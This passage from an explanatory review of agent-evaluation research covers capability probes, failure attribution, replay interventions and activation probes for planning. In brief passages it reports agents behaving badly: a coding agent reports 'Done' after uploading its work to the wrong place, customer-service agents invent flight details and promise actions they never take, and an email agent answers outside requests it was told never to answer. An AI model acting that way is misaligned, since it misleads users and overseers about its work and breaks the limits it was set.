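Hou and colleagues designed their running-total test partly to answer this question. In the first version of their paper, 20 open models took the test and attempted ten short agent tasks. The paper uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

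| Predictor | Rank correlation with agent score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 0.612 | 20 |
| Model size | 0.444 | 20 |
| 100 general questions | 0.428 | 20 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 0.411 | 15 |
| Running totals in which all updates cancel out | −0.031 | 15 |

The correlation of 0.612 (95% interval 0.360 to 0.814) means that the two tests put roughly four in five pairs of models in the same order. When Hou and colleagues controlled for model size and the general questions, in an analysis they describe as exploratory, the correlation was 0.389 (p = 0.016).

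This is the most direct evidence that a test of something like working memory predicts agent performance beyond general ability, but it is fragile. The probe predicted agent performance better than model size or the general questions did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Five of the models have two billion parameters or fewer and did badly on nearly everything. Without them, the correlation between probe and agent scores, calculated from the published figures, is just under 0.5. The best model on running totals, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 98% on them and 70% on the agent tasks, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 35% on running totals and 90% on the agent tasks.

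Another weakness is that the general questions used as controls don't separate the larger models well, since most of those models scored between 75% and 92%. Adjusting for a poor measure of general ability removes only part of the effect of general ability, and the analysis can wrongly attribute the rest to the running totals.

The probe predicted performance less well on the three agent tasks that depended heavily on state tracking (0.527) than on the other seven (0.623). If the probe worked by measuring state tracking, we would expect the opposite, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

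The paper also reports that scores on running totals correlated at only 0.279 with scores on the general questions across 15 models, and takes this as a sign that the two measure different things. The interval runs from −0.156 to 0.637, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

The latest version of the paper relates the probe to a public leaderboard for function calling, which means choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs. An established leaderboard is a better target than ten tasks the researchers wrote themselves. The latest version also compares the probe with simple arithmetic. This comparison matters because, in the first version, a single sum predicted agent scores about as well as the general questions did.

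### Rating what each task demands

Another approach is to rate how much planning and how much memory each question needs, then find the level at which a model starts to fail. ADeLe, the framework that introduced this method for language models, uses a language model to rate each benchmark question against written descriptions of demand levels. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare the method to predicting an athlete's next high jump, where it is more useful to know that the athlete can clear two metres than that they cleared 85% of past attempts.

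Prunty and colleagues applied the method in August 2026. They described 18 abilities, including planning, working memory and prospective memory, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 for each ability. They dropped two abilities, "prospective memory" and "attention and inhibitory control", because the two models' ratings for them hardly correlated (correlations of 0.09 or less). They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that needed one ability often needed others as well. One of the eight is "action planning and simulation", but working memory no longer has a separate score.

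To estimate a model's level on each ability, they compare it with what the question demands:

margin = ability − demand

A formula then combines the margins into a chance of success, giving most weight to the weakest one. Take a model with a planning level of 2.0 and a factual-memory level of 5.6, about the averages in the study, and a question that demands 3 for planning and 1 for factual memory. The margins are −1.0 and 4.6. If strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 1.8 would give an 86% chance of success. The formula gives about 42%, because the model's good memory for facts does little to help with a plan that is too hard for it. (Both figures set the formula's baseline to zero for simplicity.)

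The six systems in the study had similar profiles. They were strongest on factual memory, language and social understanding, and generally weak on planning and on reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, well ahead of the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash, at 2.37. The six systems differed much less on factual knowledge. This suggests that planning varies between models in a way that a knowledge test would not show, though the planning estimates are not fully separate from those for other abilities.

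The accuracy figures come from simulations. Prunty and colleagues invented 20 agents with known abilities, generated their answers, and checked whether the method could recover the abilities. The correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.86 for planning and averaged 0.84 across the eight groups. When they used the estimates to choose the better of two agents for a kind of work, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they used the same formula to generate and analyse the answers, so the simulation shows that the method works if the formula is right, not that real models follow it.

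In the workplace half of the study, 410 employees chose the abilities that mattered most for their main activities and divided 100 points among them. Combining these weights with the profiles put Gemini 3.1 Pro first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little. For these six systems, a single overall score would have led to nearly the same advice. The weighted scores compare systems but, as Prunty and colleagues point out, don't give the probability that a system will do a job successfully, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job required.

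### Few models, and many relatives

Estimating a correlation precisely requires many models, and there aren't many independent language models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.78, so the abilities could be nearly unrelated or closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one component explains 90% of the variation in five benchmarks, but it uses only 19 models. It also reports that coding and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent, but some correlations in that analysis may be based on as few as five models. With five models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.9, positive or negative.

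*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that in a small group of models, those that did well on one agent-safety benchmark seemed to do badly on another. This trade-off disappeared in a larger group of 18 models.

Large samples of models often contain near-copies, and related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models in an earlier study of the Open LLM Leaderboard and had 591 left after removing redundant ones. Zhu's data include the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. Six of the 20 models in the first running-totals study belong to the Qwen family. Hou and colleagues checked for the effect of related models by using one typical value per family, and the correlation with agent performance was 0.538 across 13 families.

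Models' abilities may also divide up differently from people's. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the leaderboard's tests into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. An evaluator who assumes that planning and working memory are separate in models because they are separate in people could therefore be wrong.

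Planning and memory scores can correlate strongly across models even if the two abilities depend on different parts of each model, just as arm length correlates with leg length across people. This would happen if developers who train models well improve both abilities. A developer could still damage one without affecting the other, so a strong correlation doesn't show that planning and memory are the same ability.

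## Evidence from agents' action records and internal activations

A correlation across many models can't explain why one agent missed a particular reminder. To find out, researchers can read the agent's trajectory, which shows what it did, or examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Activations can show that the model had some piece of information, such as where its goal was, and changing them can show whether the model used it.

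### Sorting failures by cause

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories: environment problems, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated errors, "catastrophic forgetting" and "memory limitation".

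In their examples, catastrophic forgetting means the agent ignores an instruction still in its context window. Memory limitation means the harness has dropped or summarised the information. These are close to the "forgotten intention" and "lost information" accounts of the missed reminder. But their full definition of catastrophic forgetting also covers instructions that have left the window, so the two categories overlap.

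Two experts independently labelled 40 of the failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The language model's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 runs, was 0.84. That is a small sample for checking thousands of labels, and it shows only that the model applies the categories much as one person does.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their overall breakdown of failures gives limited support for the claim about memory, because the two memory categories and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the total. Some labels also require a guess about the cause. In one example, an agent filters a shop's products by "New" and much later puts a "Renewed" item in the cart. Wang and colleagues label this as forgetting, but the agent may have thought "Renewed" counted as new.

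For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people label 170 failed runs with one of nine causes each, which took 62.5 hours. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average agreement was 0.89. The table shows the five causes most relevant here.

| Cause of failure | Shop assistant (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and files (44) | Other collections (45) |
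|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Didn't follow the instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Misunderstood the goal and planned wrongly | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Lacked information about what the user wanted | 33.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented or omitted information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |

Across all 170 runs, misread output caused about 31% of failures and wrong plans about 8%. None of the nine categories is for memory, so if an agent lost an instruction, the annotators would have had to classify the failure as something else, probably as not following instructions. Studies can therefore report different rates of memory failure just because they use different categories. *AgentDebug*, for example, has separate categories for memory, reflection, planning, action and system failures.

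The cloud-incident runs are the closest of these to real use. They come from Flash, an agent system that diagnoses recurring problems in production cloud services. None of its failures came from a wrong plan, but Flash follows a troubleshooting guide, so people had already done much of the planning.

Wang and colleagues also match seven reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an email-based agent system, to their seven categories. In one, an agent had been told never to answer requests from outside the organisation, but it answered one after hundreds of turns of routine correspondence. Because each category has only one incident, the matches illustrate the scheme but can't show which failures are common in real use.

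### The first error and the decisive one

Agents make many mistakes that they later correct. Barke and colleagues' annotators found 295 errors in the 44 web and file runs. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that the agent didn't recover from. An earlier dataset listed one step as the cause of a failure, but the agents had got past that step by switching from a web-browsing tool to a file-browsing one. The run failed because of a later mistake involving a file path that didn't exist.

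*Aegis* (2025) studied 142 failed runs and instead treated the first failed subtask in each as the root cause. It ignored mistakes that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome.

The cause of a failure can also be missing from the list of visible errors. Suppose the calendar agent tries to book an occupied room on Tuesday, gets an error message and picks another room. This first visible error is unrelated to the reminder. The decisive event might be Wednesday's summary, which contains only true statements but omits the reminder.

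Annotators may disagree about what caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of multi-agent systems, annotators had to choose one responsible agent and one mistaken step, and their guide told them to "Allow for some subjectivity". Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of these labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may have been problems with the labels.

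A high score can be misleading too. Some benchmarks plant a mistake in each run so that the correct answer is known. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple classifier on 311 such runs. The classifier read each step separately, without seeing the task, and found the planted mistake in every run. GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, found it in 58.8% of them. The classifier couldn't have checked whether a step contradicted an earlier one, so it must have relied on wording that gave away the planted mistakes.

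On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of planted mistakes but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted mistakes and 55% of natural ones. Evaluators therefore need to test a model on natural mistakes before using it to diagnose real failures.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

An evaluator can test a suspected cause by restoring the run to the moment just before the suspected step, correcting only that step, and letting the agent continue. The evaluator should do this several times and compare the results with reruns from the same point without the correction:

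effect = P(success | corrected step, same history) − P(success | original step, same history)

Suppose the evaluator replays the calendar run from Wednesday 20 times with the original summary, and the reminder goes out in 2 of the replays. With the missing sentence restored, it goes out in 17 of 20. This increase of 75 percentage points, from 10% to 85%, is good evidence that the summary mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model regenerates one step and the researchers measure how the range of outcomes shifts.

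A successful correction doesn't prove that the corrected step was the only cause of the failure. Ma and colleagues edited agents' plans or messages at suspected steps. The edits turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems. They also found that several edits could each repair the same run. For the calendar agent, restoring the sentence on Wednesday or repeating the instruction on Thursday might work. Prompting the agent only to check what is due is more informative, because that shouldn't help if the summary lost the instruction and the agent has no other copy.

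Restarting the whole task is a much weaker test. The agent may succeed by chance, so one success after a restart is little evidence that any particular change fixed the problem. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures in three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Restarting a failed task up to three times produced a success in 6.9% of cases. The study also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

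To avoid this problem, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded model and tool results up to the chosen step, then let the agents act freely from there. A single correction at a step that looked suspicious repaired 20.15% of failures, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random step. But only the correction at the suspicious step included guidance about what had gone wrong, so some of the benefit may have come from the guidance rather than from choosing the right step.

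One of their cases shows why an evaluator should read the repaired run as well. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. After a restart, the agents still hadn't found the data, but the system answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted it.

### Faulty steps in successful runs

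In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Two people labelled each run, and their agreement was 0.767. The runs came from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on four existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Incorrect steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
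| Questions that link several facts (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| Research with web tools (GAIA) | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

These are shares of steps, not of runs. Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, including about one incorrect step. The figures depend partly on a labelling rule. Once an agent made a mistake, the experts also marked as incorrect any later steps that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

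The share of correct steps can also be a poor way to compare agents. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They added six checks to the benchmark's own check of the result, including whether the agent followed company policy and told the customer the truth. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the benchmark's check failed at least one of the added ones. When runs had to pass every check, GPT-5's success rate in the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%.

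GPT-5 judged the runs. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline cases in which it found a violation in a successful run, and confirmed about 94% of them. The review can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, so the true share of successful runs with violations could be higher.

Most of these violations have little to do with planning. They include misstating the company's rules, inventing flight details and miscalculating refunds. GPT-5 also sometimes agreed to take an action the customer had confirmed, then never called the tool. This is weak evidence that the agent forgot its intention, because it had only just made the promise.

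An agent's trajectory includes its own reports, which can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had uploaded them to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the position of its goal, they record its activations in many situations, label each with the goal's position, and train the probe on most of the examples. If the probe predicts the position well on the rest, the activations must contain information about it.

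The model may not use the information that a probe decodes from its activations. The probe, especially a large one, might also work out the answer itself. For example, a powerful probe that can read the positions of an agent and its goal might calculate a route that the model never computed.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. If they replace the activations for one goal position with those for another and the agent heads for the new position, that is evidence that the model uses the information about the goal position. A large or imprecise change might disrupt the model in other ways, so researchers need to check that the behaviour changes as they predicted.

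### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes on an agent that had to reach a goal in a maze. Their paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The agent used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and received the whole grid as text at every move, so the task didn't test its memory.

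The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones, which a search program can calculate. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Accuracy also fell from 100% with no internal walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent wasn't just favoring certain directions.

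When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first. But it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs without a door. In another test, with a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

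A probe trained on activations from just before the model started reasoning about its move correctly predicted what was in around 70% of the grid's squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was much worse at locating walls.

These decoded maps might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent often pursued the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. But an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the agent's moves matched the best route on the real grid more often than on the decoded one. Comparing the results with those from maps that contain the same amount of random error would show how much the decoded maps explain.

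A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once from the model's activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from after. For longer sequences, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, which let it predict the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. The map probe's accuracy also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the maze as a whole to its next move.

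The probe predicted all five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, but moves in a maze aren't random. An agent that has just gone right will often go right again, so a probe could beat random guessing by learning common sequences. It could also work out a route itself from the positions of the agent and the goal. To reduce this second risk, the researchers tried probes of three sizes and found that the largest wasn't consistently the best. A probe that received no activations would be a better baseline than random guessing, because it would show how much of the accuracy comes from common sequences.

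Preliminary interventions didn't settle whether the model used this information. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the information, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers replaced them in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing everything the model computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't identify a plan inside the model.

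### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Stronger evidence of planning inside a model comes from a much shorter task, completing a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, a first line ending with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". The researchers found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

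Suppressing the activity for "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that ended with "habit". Adding activity for "green" led it to write a line that built naturally to "green". The interventions changed the words before the ending as well as the ending itself, as one would expect if the model chooses an ending and then writes towards it.

Other models may not do this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues set out criteria for planning that include an intervention, and applied them to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. On the same rhyming task, the model seemed to improvise one word at a time. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar ones.

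The calendar task lasts for days, far longer than it takes to write a line of verse. Once the harness has summarised the early work, the agent's plan exists only as text. An evaluator can change that text without looking inside the model, for example by swapping two independent steps in the agent's notes. If the agent then does the steps in the new order, the written plan is guiding its actions. If it keeps to the old order across repeated runs, it may be working out what to do afresh each day.
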